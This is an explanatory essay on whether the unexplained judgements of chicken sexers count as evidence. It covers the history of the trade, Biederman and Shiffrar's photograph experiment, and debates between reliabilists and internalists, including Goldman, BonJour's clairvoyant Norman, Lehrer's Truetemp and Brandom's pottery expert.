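# Whether Judgements That Cannot Be Explained Count as Evidence

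## What do chicken sexers do, and what question do they raise?

Some people consistently make correct judgements without being able to explain how, which is a kind of tacit skill. Almost anyone can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, for example, but few could describe how they recognise it. Philosophers who study knowledge and evidence ask what such a person's judgements are based on and how far others should trust them. Their standard example is the chicken sexer, a hatchery worker who sorts day-old chicks by sex.

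As philosophers usually tell the story, a chicken sexer sorts male and female chicks that look identical to everyone else. She picks up a chick, glances at its rear end and drops it in the correct box, perhaps a thousand times an hour, but she cannot say how she knows. She also learned without explanation, from a teacher who stood beside her and said "right" or "wrong" after each bird until she caught on. MarineLink's *Chick Sexing, Wire Rope and AI*, a column for marine engineers, tells it this way, with a Japanese expert named Hikosaburo Yogi as the teacher.

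Philosophers usually need only a sentence or two about chicken sexers. In *Elusive Knowledge*, David Lewis (1996) wrote that people know the sex of the chicken from subtle visual cues without knowing what the cues are, and he took this as one sign that knowledge does not always need a justification. Robert Brandom uses the sexer to test the idea that reliable judgement is enough for knowledge. He also repeats, as hearsay, that sexers think they go by sight but researchers have found that they go by smell. Much in these accounts is untrue of actual chicken sexers.

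### The trade

Egg producers want hens, because males eat feed, get in the way of the females and never lay. Until the 1920s, farmers had to wait about a month for chicks' combs to grow before they could tell which birds to stop feeding. Nishio (2019), in *Sexing Chicks*, traces the modern method to 1924, when three researchers at an experiment station in Chiba, Japan, found that male chicks have a slight bump at the vent, the opening below the tail. Many females had a questionable bump too. A poultry farmer named Manabu Kojima examined 20,000 chicks and wrote a guide to the different forms and colours of the bumps, which the researchers used to refine the technique. The trade therefore had a written description of its cue almost from the start.

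The bump, which sexers call the bead, is about the size of a pinhead. To see it, the worker holds the chick in one hand, squeezes out its droppings and folds the vent outwards with both thumbs and a forefinger. This handling is a separate skill, and Forsyth (1934), in *Learning to Sex Chicks*, devoted nearly all his technical advice to it. A beginner who opens the vent too little sees nothing, and one who opens it too far makes the intestine slide out over everything.

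Most of the detail about how professionals learn and work comes from *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, by the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar (1987). They interviewed five sexers who had done the job full time for an average of 24.4 years. All five had learned on live birds, with experts checking their calls afterwards. The sexers estimated that they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy. Their best performance averaged 99.4% at 960 birds an hour, and took them two to six years to reach, at roughly a million birds a year. They spent the extra years learning rare "types" of bead. One sexer put the number of types at 45 for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand.

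These estimates deserve more credence than people's estimates of their own skill usually do, because hatcheries kept careful records and used them to set sexers' pay. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each bird correctly sexed and charged 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer who handled a thousand birds an hour made $6.40 at 99% accuracy and $2.80 at 98%, and below about 97.2% she owed the hatchery money. When a bird's sex was in doubt, other sexers looked at it, and if they disagreed, someone cut it open on the spot and examined its sex organs.

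The sexers therefore had a long track record of verdicts (judgements such as "this chick is male") that someone had checked against the facts, which few experts have. But the record missed some mistakes. A sexer who was unsure could call the chick male, and an error would usually go unnoticed because hatcheries kill most male chicks within days and nobody looks at them again.

All five also said they tried to judge each chick on its own, whatever the odds. If a tray was coming out with far more males than females, they resisted the temptation to call the remaining hard cases female to even up the numbers. When they doubted their sorting, they did the whole batch again, and they almost never changed a verdict.

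The job still exists and pays well. Sexers could start at $60,000 a year, close to double what other hatchery workers earned, according to Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2017). In Europe, machines that determine sex inside the egg are taking over the work. According to an estimate in Innovate Animal Ag's *In-Ovo Sexing* (2026), about 40% of the EU's commercial laying hens in June 2026 had been sexed this way, compared with under 1% in the United States.

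### Eighteen photographs

Biederman came to the subject through a textbook figure showing the genitals of male and female chicks side by side. He studied it on and off for almost two decades and could not find the difference. The other psychologists he asked could not find it either, except for one whose claim he could not verify. Then in 1984 a newspaper profiled Heimer Carlson of Petaluma, California, who had spent 50 years sexing 55 million chicks.

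Carlson let the two psychologists interview him and watch while he sorted several hundred birds. He looked at each bead for about half a second, under magnification and a 200-watt bulb. They then gave him a copy of the baffling figure and asked him to circle the critical area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, Biederman and Shiffrar could see that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They sketched the contrast and showed it to Carlson, who agreed that it distinguished the sexes. Some of the sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

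Biederman and Shiffrar had a theoretical reason to think that a contrast like this could account for much of the skill. A convex bump looks convex from almost any angle, but its apparent length and degree of curvature change with the viewpoint. People are quick and accurate at judging differences that stay stable across viewpoints, and poor at judging those that don't. On this view, chick sexing is difficult mostly because the sexer has to know what to look for and where to look on a small, cluttered surface.

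To test this they recruited 36 students and faculty members who had no experience with chicks and showed them the 18 pictures from the figure, nine male and nine female, in scrambled order. T. H. Canfield, a poultry researcher, had published the pictures in the early 1940s to illustrate rare and difficult types. The novices judged each chick's sex by intuition alone and got no feedback. One group, at Santa Cruz, then spent about a minute reading instructions to find the two large lobes near the bottom of each picture and look between or just above their ends. A round, full shape there, like a ball or a watermelon, meant a male, while a pointed shape, like an upside-down pine tree, or a flattish one meant a female. The group then judged the pictures again in a new order. The remaining 16 novices, at Buffalo, took the test twice without the instructions. The five professionals judged the same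 pictures.

| | Correct on the 18 photographs | Expected score on an ordinary flock |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Because the pictures were unusual, Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores in the right-hand column by how often Canfield had found each type among 10,000 commercial chicks. The Buffalo group's score fell from 59.0% to 54.1% on a second attempt without the sheet.

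It seems strange that people with a minute's training did better than people with decades of it, and that professionals who are 99% accurate at work scored only 72% on the photographs. Rare types account for about half of the professionals' shortfall, and the professionals never misjudged the most common types. Biederman and Shiffrar guess that the rest of the shortfall arose because a still photograph lacks information that a live chick provides. With a live chick, a sexer in doubt can press and release the tissue and watch the bead change.

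*Sexing Day Old Chicks* (Bosk, 1974) supports that guess. Bosk learned from Lyle Scheline, a sexer with 22 years in the trade, that a male's bump is shiny and firm and keeps its shape when exposed, while a female's is dull and fades within seconds. These differences matter because, on Bosk's figures, 40% of females have a bump that resembles a male's and 20% of males have an untypical one. The novices had learned to read photographs, which cannot show a bump fading, and Biederman and Shiffrar did not expect them to do nearly so well in a hatchery, where they would also have had to handle the birds.

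More tellingly, the instructed novices tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated each group's average accuracy on every picture, then correlated these averages between groups. (A correlation near 1 means that two groups found the same pictures easy and the same ones hard, and one near 0 means that there was no such pattern.) The novices' correlation with the professionals was .21 before instruction and .82 after it. The second figure is higher than the correlation between the instructed novices' answers and their own answers a minute earlier (.63), and higher than the correlation between two randomly chosen halves of the professional group (.57).

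The shared pattern of errors is better evidence than the rise in score that the novices were now using roughly what the professionals use, because the score could also have risen if the novices had found their own way to the right answers. In one photograph of a female, for example, the camera angle makes a hollow bead look convex. All five professionals called the bird a male, and anyone else who judged by the shape of the bead would be likely to make the same mistake.

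The study used only eighteen pictures and five professionals, and the .57 in particular could easily have been different with five other professionals. The sexers told Biederman and Shiffrar that they looked for the bead but also that they were matching types. Biederman and Shiffrar think the sexers do both, using the shape rule for most birds and relying on memory of similar cases for the rare ones where the bead's shape does not show.

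### Where the legend goes wrong

People have claimed that sexers have a mysterious gift, and others have denied it, for as long as the trade has existed in North America. In *Chick Sexing*, in January 1934, Fred Beeson reported that nearly every mail brought him letters asking whether the method worked only for a few Japanese with "an extra sense". He was about 80% accurate after two weeks of very intermittent practice. He wrote that there were six types of male and four of female to learn, and that learners needed both live chicks and a textbook with photographs. "There is no mystery to it", he concluded. Beeson had met a Mr Yogo, who was then teaching in Canada and the Pacific states and is presumably the Yogi of the legend. Two newly proficient sexers from British Columbia told Beeson that without the book a student would find it extremely difficult to classify what he saw. This is hard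 to reconcile with training that consisted only of being told "right" or "wrong".

Other early teachers also showed their pupils what to look for. Students at a school in Utah began with wax models of the bead, according to a newspaper item, *Chick Sexing Is Becoming Popular*, and most then scored 75 to 80% on their first hundred live chicks. A good student could expect 90% after about 5,000. In Exeter, Ontario, Forsyth taught fifteen hatcherymen for four days, after which six scored 90 to 95% and the others at least 80%. Forsyth was setting up more schools and had good reason to advertise good results, but his figures, the Utah figures and Beeson's are all about what one would expect from Biederman and Shiffrar's experiment half a century later. A pupil who gets three in four of his first hundred chicks right is applying what he was taught, not learning an indescribable skill by guessing.

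The legend has some truth behind it. None of the five professionals in the 1987 study recalled seeing a simple diagram during training, and no sexer that Biederman and Shiffrar spoke to had seen pictures of chick genitals, including one who had attended a special school. They had learned by practice and correction, but they knew that they were looking at a bead, where it was, and roughly what shape it had in each sex.

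The sexers could not have used smell to judge photographs. Yet the five professionals correctly judged all four pictures of the most common types, and five people guessing would get all twenty judgements right about once in a million tries. It would also be odd for someone who worked by smell to need magnifying lenses and a bright lamp. If the sexers use a cue besides sight, touch is likelier, because some sorters test the tissue with a fingertip, although Scheline told Bosk that he relied on his eyes alone. The experiment cannot exclude some small contribution from smell when the bird is alive, somewhere in the gap between 84% and 99%. But for Brandom's story to be true, the sexers would have to be wrong in thinking that they use their eyes at all, and they are not.

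### Judging without knowing how

A real phenomenon remains once the errors are removed. Richard Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, writes that expert sexers will say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. His main source is R. D. Martin, a sexer who wrote a book about the profession and remembered a colleague saying of one chick: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." This is a single second-hand remark from a web page about Martin's book, so it is weak evidence for a claim about a whole profession, but it fits what Biederman and Shiffrar found. If sexers judge rare birds by their resemblance to earlier birds, they could look for the bead on a rare bird, see nothing that matched the rule, and still be right.

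Horsey collects parallels from other fields. When Britain needed people who could identify aircraft in 1940, some enthusiasts were extremely good at it, but they could not explain how they had learned the skill or how to teach it, and the training centres had to develop their methods largely by trial and error. Experienced birdwatchers identify distant birds by "jizz", their word for an overall look that they cannot break down into features. They trust it up to a point. Horsey describes a crowd that gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. When it landed nearby, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

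Horsey himself argues that none of these people is doing anything unusual. Everyone recognises chairs, dogs and tigers quickly and very accurately, and nobody can discover how they do it by introspection. According to Horsey, the sexer's skill differs only in being harder to acquire. People are innately inclined to attend to the features that distinguish faces or kinds of animal, but not to those that distinguish the vents of chicks. Somebody therefore has to direct their attention to the right place, after which they can learn unconsciously. Biederman and Shiffrar's instruction sheet did little more than direct attention, and it worked in a minute.

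Horsey also holds that such recognition depends on separate cues, even when it feels like taking in a whole at a glance. He cites reading experiments in which subjects saw a question such as "Is it a flower?" and then a single word. When the word was "rows", which sounds like "rose", they often answered yes. They must have been turning letters into sounds to reach the meaning, although practised readers have the impression of recognising whole words at sight. Horsey is arguing by analogy and ran no experiment on sexers. Biederman and Shiffrar's results support him for the common types of chick. For dogs and chairs, he has made it plausible that there are cues, but that is far from being able to list them.

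If he is right about how ordinary the sexer is, the example also applies to everyday perception. A philosopher who says the sexer has no evidence because she cannot name her cue will have to say something similar about a person who sees that there is a chair in the room.

### Unarticulated and inarticulable skill

The term "tacit" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who started from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell". His favourite example was the recognition of faces. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, he gives another example, of a man who moves his hand before his eyes and sees one unchanging hand, although its apparent colour, shape and size keep shifting. The man does this by combining many clues from his field of vision, his eye muscles and his inner ear, without attending to any of them.

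Polanyi's "can" is ambiguous. A skill may be unarticulated, meaning that its owner has not yet put it into words, or inarticulable, meaning that nobody could. The sociologist Harry Collins makes much the same distinction in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. He separates relational tacit knowledge, which people could describe if someone took the trouble, from somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, and collective tacit knowledge, which people pick up by living in a society. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, he calls the relational kind the key to telling the three apart.

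By this test, most of what a chicken sexer knows is merely unarticulated, and where it stayed that way the reasons were ordinary. Trainers in some hatcheries had no diagrams. Professionals regarded some of their methods as trade secrets, and Bosk spent two years looking for a hatchery that would let her watch. When two psychologists asked a cooperative expert to circle the right spot, it took an afternoon's work, or not much more, to put the main cue into words. If any part of the skill is inarticulable, it will be recognising the rare types or using the sense of touch. Beeson reports a Japanese saying among sexers, "learn to see with your fingers". Nobody has shown that these parts are impossible to describe, and Biederman and Shiffrar expected that an album of rare types with the critical features marked would save trainees years.

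The distinction affects how an outsider can test a skill. An outsider can test an unarticulated skill as Biederman and Shiffrar did, by finding the cue, stating it, and seeing whether other people can use it. No one can state the cue behind an inarticulable skill, so the outsider has only the track record to go by.

### Four questions

Real chicken sexers, then, are poor examples of experts who cannot explain their judgements. This matters less to the philosophy than it might, because most of the arguments need only a possible person who is reliably right but cannot say how. Such a person raises four separate questions, which discussions of the example often treat as one.

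One question is whether the chicken sexer has evidence at all. She has a belief about the chick, and it is almost certainly true. The dispute is about her possessed evidence, meaning what she herself has to go on in forming that belief. Perhaps the look of the bead is enough, whether or not she can describe it. Or perhaps nothing counts as a reason for her belief unless she could state it, at least to herself.

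Whether the sexer's verdict is evidence for other people is a separate question, which a hatchery manager can settle without any view about her mind. A verdict can serve as an indicator, as a thermometer reading does. It varies with a fact, so an observer who knows of the link can learn from it. The manager needs to know how often she is right, on what sort of birds, and how her verdicts were checked.

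Chicken sexers also raise the question of what someone who cannot explain her judgement may go on believing when others disagree with her. Hatcheries can settle a disagreement about a chick's sex by cutting the bird open. Disputes in philosophy, religion and politics have no such procedure, and a party to one of them may think that he has private evidence which he cannot put into words. Peter van Inwagen, who has used the example of the chicken sexer in this connection, supposes that he has an "incommunicable" insight into certain questions, and that David Lewis, for all his ability, lacked it. *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis* reproduces the passage.

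The last question is whether to believe a sexer who does give reasons. Her self-report, the account she gives of the cues behind her verdict, can be wrong even when the verdict is right. In Brandom's story about smell, every sexer's self-report is wrong in this way. Real sexers did better. They spoke of "round" and "pointy" shapes, and when Biederman and Shiffrar gave novices a similar rule, the novices began to get the same pictures right and wrong as the sexers did. But the sexers also said that they matched each bird against dozens or even hundreds of types, and nobody has yet found a way to check that.

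## Can someone know a thing without being able to give reasons for it?

A chicken sexer who correctly calls a chick male has a true belief. So does a visitor who guesses "male" and gets lucky, but few people would say the visitor knew. Most philosophers think a true belief needs some kind of support to count as knowledge, and they usually call this support justification. They disagree about whether the believer must have access to it.

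Internalists think that someone who knows a thing must be able to give reasons for it. They hold that whatever justifies a belief has to be something the believer can become aware of, so that she could see why the belief is likely to be true. Externalists think that facts she is unaware of can also justify it, such as the fact that people who judge as she does are nearly always right. According to Laurence BonJour, in *Epistemology*, until recently practically every philosopher who thought seriously about such questions was an internalist.

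### Goldman's theory

Reliabilism, the most discussed externalist view, holds that justification depends on how reliable the believer's way of judging is. Alvin Goldman gave it its best-known form in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, Michael Williams called the change that followed "the Reliabilist Revolution".

Goldman began by dropping the assumption that anyone with a justified belief can defend it. He then compared the ways people form beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually produce justified ones. Goldman proposed that the beliefs differ in justification because the first group of methods often leads to error and the second mostly leads to truth. He didn't specify how reliable a method must be, because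 he thought the ordinary idea of justification was vague on this point, but he did not require perfection. He also thought that some beliefs are better justified than others, so someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far away.

By a "process" Goldman meant any regular procedure in a person's head that turns inputs into beliefs. Perception can start from signals in the eye. Reasoning and memory start from earlier beliefs, and even perfect reasoning will go wrong if those are false, so Goldman asked only that such processes yield mostly true beliefs when they start from true ones. He called this conditional reliability. His definition therefore has two parts:

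- A belief is justified if it comes directly from a reliable process that does not use other beliefs.
- A belief is also justified if it comes from a conditionally reliable process that started from justified beliefs.

On this definition, a belief's justification depends on its history. Someone who had excellent evidence for a belief years ago, but has since forgotten that evidence, may still be justified in the belief even though she can no longer say why she holds it.

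The chicken sexer easily passes Goldman's test. She looks at the bead, comes to believe "male", and is nearly always right. Whether she can explain her judgement makes no difference to Goldman. He did list "mere hunch" as a bad process, and a verdict on a rare type of chick may well feel like a hunch to the sexer. But his theory sorts processes by their results, regardless of how they feel. He made the same allowance for savants who cannot report how they calculate.

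BonJour is an internalist, but he takes the case for externalism seriously and illustrates it with his German shepherd, Emma. She seemed to know that there was a squirrel on the other side of the quad, but she could not have followed an argument for this and probably had no idea what a reason was. If knowledge requires reasons, Emma knew nothing, and the same is true of small children and perhaps of most adults, who have never come across a good argument that the physical world exists or that the future will resemble the past.

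However, reliabilists have trouble saying which process they mean. Professional sexers did far worse on Biederman and Shiffrar's photographs of mostly rare types than they do at work. A verdict on a rare chick could be judged by the high reliability of sexing chicks in general or by the lower reliability of sexing rare ones. If the description were narrowed until it fitted only one chick, the process would be either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Goldman acknowledged it in 1979 but had no precise answer, and BonJour reports that reliabilists have still not found one that most of them accept.

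Robert Brandom makes a similar objection with a story about barns. A man looks at a real barn in a county full of fake barn fronts. He is bad at spotting barns within the county but good at it across the whole state, where most barns are real. Brandom doubts that anything in nature settles which area to count. In *Inferentialism and knowledge*, Zalabardo (2017) replies that the objection fails against theories that define knowledge through conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the man would believe he saw a barn if there were none. A hatchery manager can avoid the problem by using the sexer's score on the kind of flock he needs sorted. But that choice depends on what the manager wants to know, and a theory of justification needs some other way of choosing.

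### Norman the clairvoyant

BonJour's main counterexample to reliabilism, from his *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), is about a man named Norman. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects, but he has no evidence either way about whether such a power exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, and he has no other basis for the belief.

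*Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) describes three other clairvoyants BonJour presented before Norman. Samantha has evidence that the President is somewhere other than where she believes he is. Casper has often tried to confirm his power and failed. Maud's friends have given her a great deal of evidence that clairvoyance does not exist. All three ignore this evidence, and BonJour considers them irrational even though their beliefs are reliable. An externalist can agree by adding a rule that the believer must not have a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the justification she would otherwise have. The rule does not help with Norman, because he has no information about his power either way.

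BonJour thinks that Norman is irrational too, because from his own point of view Norman has no reason to think the belief is true. To support this, BonJour supposes that Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If Norman had to bet on one of the two beliefs, he should choose the one about the Attorney General. An observer who knew about Norman's power could use his belief to find out where the President is, as one uses a thermometer to find out the temperature, but Norman himself does not know about the power.

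The bet is good evidence about what Norman should do but weaker evidence about what he knows, because a reliabilist could say that Norman knows where the President is without knowing that he knows it. That position is uncomfortable, since people normally expect to be able to act on what they know.

Some externalists simply insist that Norman's belief is justified. Others reject BonJour's standard of rationality. BonJour held that people have a duty to reflect critically on their beliefs and to avoid any that, as far as they can tell, have no reliable source. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, calls this conception of responsibility highly questionable. Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, offers a counterexample. People can tell without looking whether their legs are apart, because of receptors in their muscles and joints that most of them have never heard of. Many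 of them believe that humans have only five senses, which would rule out this one, yet nobody thinks it irresponsible of them to trust it.

Fogelin's example shows that a person can reasonably trust a source she knows nothing about. But people have also looked down at their legs thousands of times and found them where they expected. Norman has never checked any of his hunches, so an internalist can accept the example and still object to Norman.

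A third reply is that Norman does have a reason to doubt his belief. Other people do not learn where the President is by having the answer pop into their heads, and Norman has no reason to think he is an exception. BonJour asks why the same suspicion would not apply to eyesight, if externalists are right that nobody needs a reason to trust their eyes. He also asks why lacking reasons for a belief should be harmless when having reasons against it can undermine it.

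Goldman had an answer to the second question. He described a man named Jones whose parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia when he was seven and that his memories of that year are inventions. Jones has good reason to trust his parents but goes on believing his memories, which are accurate. Goldman agreed that Jones is not justified. He considered requiring people to believe, on good grounds, that their beliefs come from a reliable source, but then animals and young children could not have justified beliefs. Instead, he held that a belief is unjustified if the believer could have used another reliable process that would have led her to drop it. Jones could have thought through what his parents had told him, but he didn't. On this account, reasons against a belief matter because weighing evidence is itself a reliable process.

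BonJour attacked Goldman's new requirement with the case of Cecil, a historian who reaches a correct answer by sound research. Cecil also owns a crystal ball that is usually right about such things but would have been wrong this time. He seems to fail the requirement, because he had another reliable process available and using it would have changed his mind. That result is absurd, but Goldman had already said that he meant processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what follows from it. He did not mean processes that gather new evidence, as gazing into a crystal ball does.

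BonJour also argued that the requirement does not rule out Norman's belief, because Norman has no evidence to recall. That depends on what the rest of Norman's life has been like. If he grew up among people who find things out by looking and asking, a minute's thought should make him wary of a belief that has no apparent source. To avoid this, BonJour would have to make Norman so ignorant of how people learn things that it would be hard to say what he ought to think.

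Critics also doubt that a justified belief has to be reliable. If a deceiving demon produced all of some careful investigators' experiences, nearly all their beliefs about the world would be false. But they would have reasoned as well as anyone could, and it seems harsh to call their beliefs unjustified. Mattey (2002), in *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*, describes how Goldman came to accept two ideas of justification in 1988. A strongly justified belief comes from a good method, and a weakly justified one is merely blameless. The demon's victims have only weakly justified beliefs. But nobody thinks they have knowledge, so the example leaves open which kind of justification knowledge requires.

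### Truetemp and the thermometer

In a well-known case described by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon implants a device in the head of a man called Truetemp. A sensor on his scalp measures the temperature, and the device makes him think of the correct figure. Truetemp knows nothing about the device. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never looks at a thermometer, and the device also makes him accept these thoughts without reflection. He now thinks that it is 104 degrees, and he is right, but Lehrer says that he surely does not know it.

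The case is supposed to show that a person can have correct information from an excellent source without knowing that it is correct. Lehrer makes the same point with a clock in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). Someone who reads the time from a working clock, without knowing whether it works, has the right time but doesn't know that it is right. Lehrer's test is whether she could answer "How do you know?" He accepts that animals and small children have no knowledge in this sense, and he groups them with telephones that store numbers. He regards any disagreement with philosophers who use the word "knowledge" more broadly as merely verbal.

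The Truetemp case is less decisive than it first appears, because Truetemp fails a test that Lehrer has built into the meaning of "knowledge". Mattey suggests giving each side its own sense of the word. He borrows Ernest Sosa's terms "animal knowledge", which requires only a suitable connection to the truth, and "reflective knowledge", which also requires some view of how one is connected to it. Truetemp would have animal knowledge but not reflective knowledge. Mattey calls the dispute over plain "knowledge" sterile. He may be right, but his proposal leaves open which kind of knowledge to look for in an expert.

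Some philosophers focus instead on how Truetemp got his ability. Alvin Plantinga adds that knowledge requires faculties that work as they were designed to, so true beliefs produced by a brain injury would not count. This may not exclude Truetemp, whose device works as its inventor designed it to. Sankey, in *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue*, compares him with an archer, who becomes skilled through long practice and often instruction. Truetemp has had neither, so his accurate thoughts are not a skill, and a philosopher who ties knowledge to skill need not say that he knows the temperature. Truetemp also lacks curiosity and care about his beliefs, although Sankey does not blame him, since the surgery caused this. Sankey concedes that Truetemp remains a problem for Goldman's kind of reliabilism.

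The chicken sexer does very well by Sankey's standard, because she practised for months while experts checked her calls. But practice cannot be a general requirement for knowledge, because people do not learn to see colours by taking lessons. Perhaps practice matters because correction eliminates bad ways of judging. In that case, a surgeon who spent a year testing and adjusting Truetemp's device on a bench would have corrected it in much the same way. The sexer would still differ from Truetemp in having been present for the corrections, which give her at least some idea of how well she does.

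Lehrer has another example, closer to the sexer's case, in which a woman can reliably tell real diamonds from fakes but does not realise that she can. Mattey reports that Lehrer thinks she does not know which stones are real. It is harder to agree with Lehrer here than in Truetemp's case, because nothing odd has been done to her and she is looking straight at the stones.

### Brandom's pottery expert

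Brandom discusses a similar person in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* (1998) and comes to the opposite conclusion. His example is an expert on Central American pottery who has learned over the years to tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by looking. She cannot point to any features that distinguish them, but just finds herself believing that one piece is Toltec and another is Aztec. She does not trust these beliefs, so she examines the fragments under a microscope and tests them chemically before she reports anything to colleagues. Her colleagues, however, have noticed that her first impressions are usually right. Brandom thinks that when the tests confirm her impression that a fragment is Toltec, her colleagues can reasonably say that she already knew it was Toltec before she ran the tests.

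Brandom concludes that reliability can sometimes be enough for knowledge, even if the knower has no reasons to offer and would not claim to know. This requires the expert to believe her first impression, and it isn't obvious that she does. If she refuses to rely on an idea until the laboratory has confirmed it, she may only suspect that it is true. It is also slightly strange that she has not noticed how reliable she is, since every test she has run checked her first impression and she could go through her files to see how often she was right.

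If she did go through her records, she would gain a reason for her verdicts, and Brandom sees that this changes how the chicken sexer bears on the dispute. A sexer who knows her own record can argue: "I am inclined to say that this chick is male, and I am usually right about such things, so it is probably male." She still cannot name the cue, but she has a good reason for her verdict, and an internalist can accept it because she has access to every part of it. Professional sexers are in this position, because they know their hatchery records. The usual chicken sexer is therefore no counterexample to internalism, and only a sexer who is unaware of her own reliability could be one.

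One might object that no working sexer goes through this argument, since she has less than four seconds for each bird. Goldman's paper distinguishes having a justified belief from being in a position to have one. The sexer's record puts her in a position to believe "male" for a good reason, whether or not she thinks of the record at the time. For her actual belief to be justified in the internalist's sense, the record would have to be part of why she holds it. It could be part of the reason without her consciously thinking of it. She would presumably stop trusting her verdicts if she learned that her accuracy had collapsed, which suggests that she had been relying on her record all along.

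### Could a whole community do without reasons?

Brandom accepts that people can sometimes know a thing without being able to give reasons for it, but he argues that this could not be the only kind of knowledge a community had. He therefore does not think that reliabilists can build a whole theory of knowledge on such cases. Part of his argument is that a believer has to understand what follows from a claim, what it rules out and what would count in its favour. A parrot trained to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red may become very reliable, but it lacks this understanding and so does not believe that anything is red. On his view, people who could never give a reason for anything would, like the parrot, respond reliably to the world without believing anything, and so without knowing anything.

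He also points out that calling someone reliable involves reasoning. When the pottery expert's colleagues credit her with knowledge, they are prepared to infer "this is Toltec" from "she thinks it is Toltec", so they have a reason for the belief even though she has none. If nobody in a community could make this kind of inference, nobody there could recognise a reliable person.

How much this proves depends on what one thinks of Emma. Goldman says that animals and young children can have justified beliefs, and a reliabilist who agrees will not accept that believing requires so much reasoning. The argument about colleagues shows only that nobody in such a community could recognise this sort of knowledge, and a reliabilist holds that people can have knowledge that nobody recognises.

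Even if Brandom is right about belief, it follows only that people must be able to reason about chicks to have beliefs about them, not that they need a reason each time they call a chick male. Everyone in a hatchery could be accurate without knowing it, provided they knew what "male" meant and what would show them to be wrong. The same could be true of any number of other subjects, so the argument does not show that knowledge without reasons is rare.

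Knowing something without having any reason for it may be rare because people tend to find out what they are good at. Most people cannot say how they recognise a friend's face, but they know that they seldom get it wrong, so they have the same kind of reason as a chick sexer who knows how often she is right. Someone who has forgotten where she learned a fact usually knows that her memory for such facts is decent. To have no reason, a person must be reliable without noticing it, which is difficult to keep up for long if she ever learns whether her judgements were right.

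### Three sexers

The differences between these theories are easiest to see with three equally accurate sexers. The first is a trainee who reached 95% last week but does not know it because her teacher has not shown her the latest tallies. The second is an expert who knows from her record how accurate she is. The third works at a hatchery that has mixed up its files, and she has good reason to believe her manager when he tells her that she gets a third of her birds wrong.

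| | Reliabilism without Goldman's extra requirement | Reliabilism with it | Internalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee unaware of her accuracy | Justified | Justified, unless evidence she already has should make her doubt | Not justified by her accuracy |
| Expert with a known record | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| Expert misinformed about her record | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |

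Reliabilists and internalists agree that an expert who knows her record is good can know something without being able to give reasons for it, but reliabilists credit her with knowledge because she is accurate, and internalists because she knows that she is.

The misinformed expert is in the same situation as Jones. If she ignores her manager and goes on believing her verdicts, Goldman's extra requirement counts against her, and internalists object to her for the same reason they object to Maud. If she believes him, she will probably stop believing her verdicts, leaving no belief to assess. A colleague who knew about the mix-up could still ask her to guess and learn something from the answer. Brandom's conclusion about his pottery expert does not settle whether that colleague could say the misinformed expert knew all along. The pottery expert also distrusts her own eye, but nobody has given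 her evidence that it is bad.

The theories disagree most clearly about the trainee. A simple reliabilist would say that she knows the sex of the chick, just as the expert does. Her case is less certain under Goldman's requirement. If she remembers getting a quarter of her chicks wrong last month and has no reason to think she has improved, perhaps she ought to doubt herself. In that case, her old mistakes cancel the justification that her new skill would otherwise have given her. Lehrer would say that she has correct information but not knowledge. On Brandom's account, her teacher can say that she knows, because the teacher has seen the tallies.

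BonJour tentatively suggests that internalists and externalists may have different ideas of justification that answer different questions. The teacher wants to know whether the trainee's verdicts are likely to be true, and can find out by studying her from the outside. The trainee wants to know what reason she has to think her own belief is true, and she cannot answer with tallies she has not seen. BonJour adds that a person may use outside studies of her own reliability when only a narrow range of her beliefs is in question. A trainee who saw the tallies could therefore use them as the expert does.

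Until she sees them, her belief is justified, on an internalist view, only if she has some other reason for it. The bead looks a certain way to her, even if she could not describe how, and that look may count as a reason. If it does, she has had one since she learned to recognise the look.

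## Is the skill itself evidence, or a way of using evidence?

Suppose an expert sexer and a visitor to the hatchery look at the same bead under the same lamp, and both believe the chick is male. The expert is justified, at least if she knows her track record, and the visitor is only guessing. Since they are looking at the same thing, it is not obvious what the expert has that the visitor lacks.

The question is hardest for evidentialists, who think that justification depends only on evidence. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, gave this view its best-known form. On their definition, believing a claim, disbelieving it or suspending judgement about it is justified for a person at a given time if and only if that attitude fits the evidence the person has at that time. Someone who looks at a lawn in daylight should believe that something green is in front of him, and someone who has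 tasted sugar should disbelieve that it is sour. Everyone should suspend judgement about whether the number of ducks in existence is even, because nobody's evidence favours even over odd.

Evidentialism implies that two people with exactly the same evidence are justified in believing the same things. So if the expert is justified and the visitor is not, an evidentialist has to find some evidence that only the expert has.

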